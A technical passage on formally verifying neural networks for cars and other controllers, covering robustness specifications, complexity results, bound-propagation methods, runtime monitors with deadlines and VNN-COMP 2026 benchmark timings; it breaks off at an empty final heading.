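Most robustness proofs for images cover a box, the set of images in which each pixel value may change by up to ε independently of the others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses one image of a handwritten digit and one value of ε as its example of a verification problem. Perturbations on a road seldom have this form.

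Suppose again that ε is 2 levels out of 255. Glare that brightens the whole picture by 10 levels is outside the box, even though a single number describes it and a person would barely notice it. A sticker changes only a few pixels, but it may change them by 100 levels or more. The false signs in the poster experiment appeared where there was no sign to alter, so a verifier would need a specification that covers every scene without a sign to rule them out.

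A very small camera movement can take an image outside the box. If a camera moves sideways by a distance s, an object at distance Z shifts in the image by fs/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose that f is 1,000 and that the edge of a sign 10 metres away separates a dark area of level 50 from a bright one of level 200. A pixel on that edge changes by 2 levels when the image shifts by 2/150 of a pixel, which takes a camera movement of only 0.13 millimetres.

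The box also contains vast numbers of images that no camera would record, in which each pixel has been raised or lowered slightly in a pattern tuned to the network. A verifier may find a counterexample among them that is irrelevant to driving. It is therefore weak evidence that a car is dangerous if a proof fails, or that it will cope with rain if the proof succeeds.

Critics take this to mean that proofs about small boxes are irrelevant in practice. Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, accepts much of this criticism for deliberate attacks. An attacker is unlikely to be able to edit the digital frames inside a car, and one who could would have simpler and more damaging options than a subtle perturbation.

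Rossolini defends the small box, which contains every change to the image up to ε, as a tool for safety rather than security. A proof for the whole box covers the worst noise of that size, whatever causes it. It also shows that the network's decision doesn't flip close to the image, a basic form of smoothness that testing cannot establish.

This is a good defence, but a small box covers only a modest amount of noise. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the sensor adds independent, normally distributed noise to each, the box has to extend about 4.65 standard deviations in each direction to contain the whole picture 99% of the time. With an ε of 2, the standard deviation can then be at most 0.43 levels. A camera at night can easily be noisier than that, and a larger picture needs an even wider box. Noise that takes a picture outside the box will usually do no harm, because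 random noise is rarely the worst case, but the proof no longer guarantees this.

The value of a proof about single frames also depends on the rest of the car. Wang and colleagues point out that if a car stores the signs it detects, a defence against a hiding attack has to work in only one stretch of the approach. A proof that the sign is recognisable in every frame of one stretch would therefore be enough to protect the whole approach. To protect against false signs, the proof would have to hold in every stretch.

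### Specifying motion, weather and shape

Some realistic changes fit the existing tools well. A sticker of unknown colour can be represented as a box in which the covered pixels may take any value and the others stay fixed. If its position is also unknown, the specification needs one box for each possible position, and the competition's format allows a specification to combine several boxes. A 5 by 5 pixel patch has 784 possible positions in a 32 by 32 pixel picture. This still describes a flat, square patch in a still picture, whereas a sticker on a real sign appears to grow and change shape as the car approaches.

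Other perturbations change pixels together. For uniform glare, the input set contains the images x + b, where x is the original image and b is a single number, say between 0 and 30, added to every pixel. The smallest box around this set lets each pixel rise by up to 30 independently, so it includes far more images and makes a spurious counterexample likely.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the competition's format, VNN-LIB, could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, the kind needed here. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a richer language and also handles nonlinear operations. Under the older format, researchers got round the limit by building the link into the network, adding a first layer that takes b as input and produces the brightened picture. The verifier then had to consider only a range of values for b.

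The same idea works for camera motion. The input is the camera's position, and the geometry of the scene determines what each pixel shows. MetaRoom, a benchmark from the annual competition, applies this to pictures of indoor objects. This is much closer to a robot's situation than letting each pixel vary independently within a fixed range, but the camera shifts in MetaRoom are only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

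The car approaching the wall travels 0.00001 metres in half a microsecond. Between two camera frames it travels 67 centimetres, which would take roughly 33,000 ranges of plus or minus 0.00001 metres to cover. A single wider range is harder to verify because each pixel could show more parts of the scene, and the limits on its value widen until they are too loose to prove anything. The verifier also needs an accurate model of the scene, which a car on an unfamiliar road doesn't have.

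Rain, fog and changes of shape have no equally simple geometry, so researchers have turned to generative models, networks that learn from examples to produce images. A generator g takes a few variables z, for instance the heaviness of the rain and the height of the sun, and produces a picture g(z). The verifier treats the generator and the classifier f as one network and tries to prove that

f(g(z)) = c for every z in Z,

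where c is the correct class and Z is the permitted range of the variables. The input now has a handful of dimensions instead of thousands, although the combined network is larger.

The 2026 competition included a problem set of this type, called dist_shift, in which a generator slants handwritten digits before a network classifies them. The competition has also used a generator that draws the view from a car, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

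A proof of this kind applies only to pictures that the generator can produce. If the training examples contained no water drops on the lens, the generator may never draw any, in which case the proof does not cover them. The labels may also be wrong. If the generator draws a vehicle 20 metres away when the input specifies 25, and the second network has learned the same mistake from the same data, the verifier can prove that the two networks agree even though both have the distance wrong.

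One partial remedy is to add a small box around each generated picture and prove that f(g(z) + δ) = c for every change δ up to ε. The proof then covers any real photograph that differs from some generated picture by no more than ε per pixel. Nobody can prove that every photograph of rain is this close, but engineers can test a sample. If they check 10,000 independent photographs and all pass, then at 95% confidence, up to about 3 in 10,000 other photographs taken in the same conditions could still fall outside the proof. At 30 frames per second, that could mean one uncovered frame roughly every two minutes.

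## What complexity theory says about verifying before a deadline

Even a well-chosen specification helps a running machine only if the verifier can decide it before the deadline. Results from complexity theory are discouraging for exact verification, because every known complete verifier can take exponentially long on some networks. Some faster methods have almost constant running times, but they fail to prove some true properties.

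Most of the results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs max(0, z). The neuron is active when z is positive and it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative and it outputs 0. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input. Verification is difficult because we don't know which neurons are active. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that a network whose neurons don't switch between states can be verified by linear programming, for which fast algorithms exist.

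### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. If the output conditions describe the forbidden outputs, such an input is a counterexample.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In verification, the evidence is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time verifier would therefore also solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody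 has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A safety proof needs the answer "no", meaning that no counterexample exists, and membership in NP does not guarantee short evidence for that answer.

The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with four variables and three clauses:

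(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not A" as 1 − A. For a clause with the three values p, q and r, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last neuron adds up the clauses, so the output is 3 exactly when the whole formula is true. Setting A to 1 and the other variables to 0 gives 3. Setting A and C to 1 and B to 0 makes the second clause false, and the output is at most 2. To decide whether the output can reach 3, a verifier has to solve the logic problem.

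The inputs of a real network can also lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, every clause neuron outputs 1, and the network appears to satisfy any formula at all, even a contradictory one. The construction therefore needs extra neurons that rule out intermediate values. Katz and colleagues proposed neurons that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this does not work, since the result is also 0 for values in the middle, such as ½. Their replacement is

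ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, where Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. With these repairs, the theorem holds.

The problem remains hard even for some simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided they can be deep. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows, however, Sälzer and Lange's method runs in polynomial time, because it can try every combination of active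 and inactive neurons and solve one linear program for each.

### From the worst case to an actual network

NP-completeness describes how the hardest cases grow as networks get larger, but it doesn't give a running time for a particular network. If a network has k undecided neurons, which could be either active or inactive within the input set, there are at most 2^k combinations to check, so the running time always has a limit. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLUs each. If all of them are undecided, the limit is 2^300 linear programs, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too large to be useful as a worst-case execution time.

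*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes a verifier that leaves open whether a neuron is active or inactive for as long as possible, and splits the problem into those two cases only when it has to. The paper explains that this delay often lets the verifier skip large parts of the search. In tests on aircraft networks, the number of nested splits always stayed well below 300. Running times still varied widely. On one of these networks, proving local robustness took anywhere from one second to about four hours, depending on the input and the size of the perturbation.

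However, the hard networks in the theory might depend on exact coincidences among the weights, in which case trained networks would hardly ever resemble them. There is an encouraging precedent in the simplex method for linear programming, which is very slow on some contrived problems but becomes fast on average when the numbers in any problem are changed slightly at random. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines mathematically whether noise makes verification easier in the same way. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight and constant of a network whose original values lie between −1 and 1.

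Soltanalian's networks again encode 3-SAT formulas, but now the largest output is at least m/60 above or below the threshold, where m is the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it is usually smaller than that margin, and the chance that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was always exact, and fast on average once the noise is added, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider impossible.

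This rules out one general explanation for why verification might be easy in practice. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and lists conditions under which fast exact verification may still be possible, including a limited number of undecided neurons, a fixed number of inputs and training that leaves wide margins. Worst-case hardness can also differ from difficulty in practice. In early experiments by Kuper and colleagues, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones, even though verifying narrow networks is NP-complete.

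The number of inputs strongly affects how long a controller can take to verify. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. A network with d inputs and H hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(Hd) regions, and a verifier can examine them one at a time. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no method is substantially faster in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

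A controller with two inputs, speed and distance, and one hidden layer of 50 neurons has at most about 50^2 = 2,500 regions. With five layers of 20 neurons, the limit is 20^10, or about 10^13, still far below the 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of 100 undecided neurons. For a network that reads a small colour picture, which has 3,072 inputs, the limit based on inputs is too large to be useful.

### Bounding one small network in three ways

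Practical verifiers avoid examining every region by computing limits on the output. The simplest useful example has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1. Suppose the specification requires y to be less than 1.5.

Interval propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval propagation ignores the fact that the two neurons share an input.

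Linear bound propagation keeps that record by expressing the limits in terms of x. If a neuron's weighted sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the straight line

u(z − l)/(u − l)

lies on or above ReLU(z) over the whole range. Here l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is 1. This proves that y is less than 1.5.

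Splitting on the sign of x also works. If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. If x is at most 0, then y = −x. In both cases, y is at most 1.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) explains that a verifier can bound ReLU(x) from below with any line αx where α is between 0 and 1. The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, suppose the verifier must prove that 2ReLU(x) − x, which equals |x|, is always greater than −0.5 for x between −1 and 1. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives the lower bound (2α − 1)x. If α is 0 or 1, this bound can be as low as −1, and the proof fails. If α is ½, the bound is always 0, and the proof succeeds. The standard method, CROWN, sets α by a fixed rule, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts it repeatedly to tighten the bound.

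In some cases no choice of lines is good enough. Consider a network with four neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x),

again for x between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 0.5, and the specification requires it to stay below 0.75. The upper lines for the first two neurons add up to 1, as before. The lower lines for the other two are multiples of x − 0.5, which is 0 when x is 0.5. At that point the limit on f is 1 whatever slopes the verifier chooses, so the proof fails.

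Branch and bound combines the lines with splitting. For x of 0 or less, all four neurons are decided and f is exactly −0.5. For x of 0 or more, the first two neurons contribute exactly x, and the verifier can replace the other two with the line x − 0.5, which leaves x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves keep f below 0.75, so one split completes the proof. Four undecided neurons could have 2^4 = 16 combinations of states. Only three occur in this network, apart from the switching points, and the verifier did not have to separate all three.

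Networks with many inputs can take much more work to verify. If k inputs vary independently, and each has one neuron that switches on or off depending on that input's sign, all 2^k combinations of neuron states occur. If the bounds remain too loose until the last neuron's state is fixed, the verifier has to check every combination, which means 1,024 cases for 10 neurons and about a billion for 30.

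A slightly larger example in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) also shows the gaps between the methods. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Interval propagation bounds the output between −56 and 32, and linear bounds computed backwards from the output give −42 to 24.3. Working through the regions by hand gives a true range of −33 to about 18.9. A specification that the output must stay below 20 therefore holds, but neither kind of bound proves it without splitting.

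### Cost compared with running the network

A verification method's running time is naturally measured in passes, where one pass is the time the network takes to compute its ordinary output. Interval propagation takes only a few passes because it can store each interval as a midpoint and a radius. The midpoints go through each layer like an ordinary input, and the radii go through a copy of the layer in which every weight is made positive. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, report about two passes. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives a figure of four for a version that handles the upper and lower limits separately.

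Linear bounds take more computation than intervals because the verifier starts from a neuron and substitutes linear expressions backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. It can do this for the final outputs alone and use intervals for the neurons in between. But the line above a ReLU depends on l and u, the lower and upper limits of its input, so for tighter results the verifier has to repeat the backward pass for every neuron whose limits it needs. α-CROWN repeats the whole procedure each time it adjusts the slopes.

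The table applies these growth rates to a controller with 100 hidden neurons and one output. The figures are rough because the rates leave out constant factors.

| Method | Cost in ordinary passes | Controller with 100 neurons | Is the time predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | Yes |
| Linear bounds for outputs, intervals elsewhere | Proportional to the number of outputs | A few | Yes |
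| Linear bounds for every neuron | Proportional to the number of neurons | About 100 | Yes, if it skips no neurons |
| The same with 20 slope adjustments | 20 times as many | About 2,000 | Yes, if the number of steps is fixed |
| Branch and bound with k undecided neurons | Up to 2^k times the cost of one case | Up to 2^k × 100 | No |

Suppose one pass takes 10 microseconds. Interval propagation then takes 20 to 40 microseconds, linear bounds for every neuron take about 1 millisecond, and 20 slope adjustments take about 20 milliseconds. All of these fit within a 50-millisecond control period. If branch and bound spends 1 millisecond on each fully split case, it is guaranteed to finish in time with five undecided neurons, which need at most 32 milliseconds, but not with six, which may need 64. Each doubling of the computer's speed, or of the number of cases a graphics processor handles at once,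 allows only one more undecided neuron.

Even linear bounds can take too long to compute for image networks. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues used for small colour images has about 230,000 hidden neurons. If one pass through it takes 1 millisecond, interval propagation takes 2 to 4 milliseconds, which fits easily between two camera frames. Computing linear bounds for every neuron would take almost four minutes.

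The predictable methods perform the same sequence of arithmetic on every input, so an engineer can bound their running time in the same way as the network's. Some shortcuts weaken this advantage. LeCates and Wu's program Luna skips the backward pass for neurons that interval propagation has already shown to be always active or always inactive. This lowers the average running time, but the number of skipped neurons varies with the input, so an engineer calculating the worst-case execution time has to assume that Luna skips none.

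This predictability comes with a loss of precision, because the intervals usually grow looser with every layer. Gowal and colleagues write that the intervals can be quite weak for networks trained in the ordinary way. They showed that training a network to have tight intervals can compensate. Even so, their best network left about 68% of CIFAR-10 test images either misclassified or without a proof for perturbations of up to 8 levels out of 255. That figure came from an exact solver allowed ten minutes per image, so intervals alone could not have done better.

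### Stopping at the deadline

Branch and bound has no useful limit on its running time, but an engineer can impose one. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes its method as a complete verifier that is "also a strong incomplete verifier when stopped early". Stopping early is safe because every case, finished or not, has a valid upper bound on the output, and the largest of these bounds holds for the entire input set.

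In the four-neuron example, a verifier that stops before the first split can report that f is at most 1. This bound is correct and might be enough for another purpose, but it does not prove that f is below 0.75. Unless the verifier has already found a counterexample to report, the result is inconclusive.

The scoring of the annual VNN-COMP competition discourages guessing. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A verifier that guessed whenever its time ran out would have to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points.

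For a deadline of 50 milliseconds, a designer could run interval propagation first, then linear bounds, and then split cases until time runs out. Every method gives valid bounds, so the verifier can keep the tightest ones. Only the first two steps need a worst-case execution time, because the third can stop when a timer expires. The deadline is then easy to meet, but if the usual assumptions are right, complexity theory rules out a guarantee that the answer will be conclusive on every network.

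### How far ahead a monitor has to look

A verifier inside a monitor has a further timing problem, because the car keeps moving while the check runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, by Thomas Henzinger, Konstantin Kueffner and Emily Yu, contains a theorem about this. Their monitor observes the machine every e seconds and checks the conditions of the neural certificate, the network that scores each state's safety, over a region that contains the reachable set for the lookahead horizon. Let h be the warning time that the machine needs, for instance to brake to a standstill. If the monitor can check a horizon of

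2e + h

in less than e seconds, it is sound: whenever its verdict is positive, the certificate's conditions hold for at least the next h seconds.

The 2e accounts for two delays. A check that starts from an observation at time t may not finish until almost t + e. The system then relies on that check's verdict until the next check finishes, which may be almost t + 2e. The verdict must still cover the next h seconds at that point, so it has to cover the period up to t + 2e + h.

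The car approaching the wall at 20 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to stop. With an observation every 50 milliseconds, the monitor has to check 2.6 seconds ahead and finish in less than 50 milliseconds. The car travels 2 metres in the extra 0.1 seconds. The monitor has no verdict during the first period, so the proof also assumes that someone has verified the first e + h seconds, here 2.55, before the car sets off.

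If a check takes longer than one period, the monitor can still start a new one at each observation and run several in parallel. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu state that a similar guarantee is possible if the computing time stays constant. By the same reasoning as before, a check that takes up to m periods needs m parallel threads and a horizon of (m + 1)e + h. A check of 180 milliseconds would need four threads and a horizon of 2.75 seconds. This works only if the threads don't slow each other down, and the longer horizon enlarges the region to verify.

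The theorem assumes a running time for the check but does not show that any verifier achieves it, and the paper reports only average times per step for the satellite experiment. A timer can enforce the assumed running time. The paper assumes that the verifier is always right, but the soundness proof uses only the correctness of positive answers. The monitor therefore stays sound if the verifier returns a negative answer whenever it runs out of time, as long as the timer is reliable.

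The drawback is that a timeout can raise a false alarm. In the published algorithm the alarm is permanent, because the monitor never returns to a positive verdict after a negative one. At 20 checks per second, one timeout in every 100,000 checks would set off the alarm about every 83 minutes. A practical system would need a rule for resetting the alarm.

The paper also uses a count of grid points to give a reason to expect the check to be computationally feasible. Suppose that a machine's state consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and that the quantity to be checked changes by at most L times the distance between two states. A simple verifier can check it to a precision of c by testing points spaced c/L apart. Covering the entire space takes about (L/c)^d points, whereas covering a single path of length 1 takes only about L/c. If L/c is 100 and the state has six numbers, as for the satellite,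 the entire space takes 10^12 points and the path takes 100. For a car described only by speed and distance, the entire space takes 10,000 points, so checking all of it before deployment would be easy.

The comparison understates the monitor's work, because the future path is unknown and the monitor has to check a region around it. That region has as many dimensions as the space. With six dimensions and L/c again at 100, a cube with sides of 0.05 needs about 5^6, or 15,625 points, and one with sides of 0.1 needs a million. Uncertainty about the machine's future grows with the horizon, so any increase in 2e + h adds to the number of points the monitor has to check.

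The paper's verifier examines the linear regions of the certificate network instead of a grid, and its workload also varies. If no unsafe state is within reach, it has no regions to examine. Near the edge of the certified safe area it may have to examine many, so the check tends to be slowest when the machine is closest to danger.

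## How long the leading verifiers take on benchmarks

Counting passes shows which methods could meet a deadline in principle, but a verifier's actual running time also depends on its code, the network and the computer. The annual competition VNN-COMP publishes many such times. It tests how many problems a tool can solve within minutes, so the 2026 competition set no deadlines of 33 or 50 milliseconds. Its detailed results still show roughly how far the leading tools are from such deadlines.

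### Rules that ignore speed

An instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a timeout, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Their timeouts add up to 132.2 hours, an average of about 141 seconds per instance. One of the shortest timeouts, 20 seconds in the safeNLP benchmark of sentence classifiers, is as long as 400 control periods of 50 milliseconds.

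One benchmark was designed to encourage fast verification. Its proposers, quoted by Ladner and colleagues, point out that verifying a single instance can take days, which is hard to justify in safety-critical work. They therefore chose what they call a small timeout, which averages 30 seconds.

The organisers ran all thirteen tools on two types of rented Amazon computer, which cost the same and would both be large to install in a car. Ten tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The other three used one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

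A tool earns the same points for a correct answer after one second as after a hundred. Cutting a proof from two seconds to 20 milliseconds therefore doesn't raise its score, but solving one more instance with a slower method does. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, however many instances it contains.

The organisers also adjusted the timeouts for each tool's start-up time, which they took to be its shortest time on trivial networks. Start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Excluding start-up time makes sense for online verification too, since a car could load its verifier once before setting off.

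### Which tools solved most

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%. The table compares it with five other tools.

| Tool | Processor | Start-up | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Graphics | 5.6 s | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Graphics | 1.7 s | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
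| PyRAT | Graphics | 7.5 s | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Graphics | 3.2 s | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | Ordinary | 3.6 s | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | Ordinary | 0.9 s | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The totals depend heavily on safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 of the instances. Its networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved every safeNLP instance. Without safeNLP, the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved falls from 94% to 91%. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, so it knew some of the problems unusually well, although it removed the easiest instances from several of them.

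Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. Bak had already written nnenum and helps organise the competition, so a beginner might not have managed this. Still, if two people can build a leading verifier in two months, programming effort no longer convincingly explains the shortage of verifiers that run during operation.

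### Answers within one second

ACAS Xu is the most informative benchmark for a controller with a short deadline, because its 45 aircraft networks are small and have only five inputs each. When Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on these networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within a timeout of 116 seconds.

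α,β-CROWN solved at least 57 of the 186 in less than one second. These included all 47 counterexamples, which took roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds each. Its proofs took longer, mostly 1.4 to 2.5 seconds. nnenum was faster on easy instances despite having no graphics processor. It solved at least 118 of the 186 in less than one second, and 79 of those answers were proofs.

Four of nnenum's proofs have published times below 50 milliseconds, the shortest being 10 milliseconds, but these times are too imprecise to show that nnenum would meet a 50-millisecond deadline. nnenum needs at least 0.9 seconds to start, so the published times evidently exclude start-up. If start-up takes 0.95 seconds on one run and 0.90 on another, subtracting it can create an error of 50 milliseconds. To find out which proofs meet the deadline, someone would have to keep the verifier loaded and time each check separately.

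The times also vary a great deal between similar problems. The first 45 instances evidently test the same property on 45 networks that differ only in their trained parameters. nnenum needed between 1 and 77.5 seconds for these proofs. PyRAT's times varied much less, from 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, but it took 25.4 seconds on an instance with a different property. A worst-case execution time estimated from measurements can therefore be far too low. An engineer who measured only the first 45 runs might conclude that PyRAT always finishes within three seconds.

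Another benchmark, cersyve, tests verifiers on neural certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A verifier must check each certificate's conditions over the whole permitted state space, whereas the monitor of Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu checks only the region that the machine could soon reach. α,β-CROWN found each of the six counterexamples in less than 0.2 seconds and needed about one to three seconds for each of the six proofs. The proofs were quick for work before deployment but 20 to 60 times too slow for a 50-millisecond period. Checking a smaller region might well take less time, but the competition did not test this.

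### What a simple verifier can do

Branch and bound makes running times hard to predict. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, partly to find out how much a verifier can prove without it. SuperSimple first attacks the network with projected gradient descent. If it finds no counterexample, it tries to prove the property with CROWN's linear bounds and then with α-CROWN's adjusted ones. If the bounds are still too loose, it reports "unknown" instead of splitting the problem.

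SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. Simple methods therefore expose many faulty networks but leave most of the competition's true properties unproved.

The comparison put SuperSimple at a disadvantage in several ways. It ran without a graphics processor, and the organisers count 17 benchmarks for it against 24 for α,β-CROWN. The proposers of some image benchmarks had also removed the instances that CROWN can prove. This filtering explains much of SuperSimple's failure to prove any property in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. Unlike these filtered benchmarks, the images from a car's camera would include easy ones.

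On some other benchmarks, SuperSimple came close to the best tools. It solved 149 of 150 malware-detection instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On the benchmark meant to encourage speed, it solved 147 of 180 instances, while the winner solved 152. But most of those 147 answers were counterexamples. SuperSimple proved 21 properties, and the winner proved 25.

It proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu. Fourteen took between 6.46 and 6.59 seconds, and the other 40, which presumably needed the extra α-CROWN stage, took between 9.50 and 9.82 seconds. The times within each group differ by only a few per cent, which supports the argument that a fixed sequence of calculations is predictable.

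These times are also surprisingly long for networks with 300 neurons. The estimate of about one millisecond for linear bounds on a 100-neuron controller included only the arithmetic, whereas SuperSimple runs an attack first and relies on a general-purpose software library. On the same type of computer, nnenum proved each of the same 54 properties in less than 0.4 seconds. Much of the 6.5 seconds is therefore avoidable. A program written for one particular controller could probably be faster still, but the competition gives nobody a reason to write one.

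### Large networks and small pictures

The competition now includes networks much larger than the handwritten-digit classifiers and small controllers used in earlier research. The table shows the winner's results on some of them.

| Benchmark | Network and input | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Average timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters, colour photographs with 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes |
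| YOLO | Reduced object detector, 52 by 52 pixel images | 66 of 72 | 5 minutes |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters, 32 by 32 pixel images | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic signs | About 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, images 30 to 64 pixels wide | 36 of 45 | 8 minutes |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 parameters, six inputs | 80 of 80 | 27 seconds |

The specifications for VGG16, a well-known image classifier, range from letting a single pixel change to letting all of them change. When only one pixel can change, most of the network's neurons may be known to be active or inactive from the start, so the problem may be easier than the number of parameters suggests. A proof about VGG16 is therefore not necessarily comparable to a proof about an industrial vision system.

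This benchmark uses a modified version of a detector from the YOLO family of object detectors. The benchmark's proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification easier. The verifier must prove that, after any permitted change to the image, at least one predicted box still identifies the object with enough confidence. A high-definition camera frame (1,920 by 1,080) has more than 700 times as many pixels as each of the benchmark's images.

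Many vision systems use transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. The two transformers in the competition have three attention heads per layer and classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The specifications allow each pixel value to change by just one level out of 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, although it finished tenth overall. This may be a real advance in verifying transformers, but the result needs an independent check. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten penalised answers elsewhere in the competition.

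The traffic-sign networks are closer to the road tests with altered signs. They store most of their parameters as single bits to save memory and energy, as an onboard computer might require. All 36 instances that α,β-CROWN solved were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. For most of the specifications, then, the network lacked the required robustness, and a faster verifier would only have shown this sooner.

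The quadrotor benchmark shows that network size is a poor predictor of difficulty. Its network has only 275 parameters, and the task is to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 properties and found 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any of the 68.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by training it to have tight bounds, as Gowal and colleagues did with intervals. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method of this type and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. After 1,000 seconds, the time a camera takes to record about 30,000 frames, the verifier had left 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) undecided.

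The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% for one network to 14.3% for a wide CIFAR-10 network, with permitted changes of two levels. The wide network classified 85.4% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.3%. A narrower network was slightly less accurate, at 83.5%, but the verifier proved robustness for 66.0% of the pictures and timed out on only 6.6%.

It isn't clear from these figures which network is more robust. If all the undecided properties were true, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%. So when verification is slow, an engineer may be unable to tell whether a change has improved a network, even with no deadline for the proof.

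Kaulen turned 60 of the tasks into a competition benchmark. Of the ten instances for each network, three had timed out and three had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but completed no proofs. Kaulen deliberately chose hard instances, so these scores are much lower than the tools would achieve on randomly chosen pictures.

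### Times for a complete control loop

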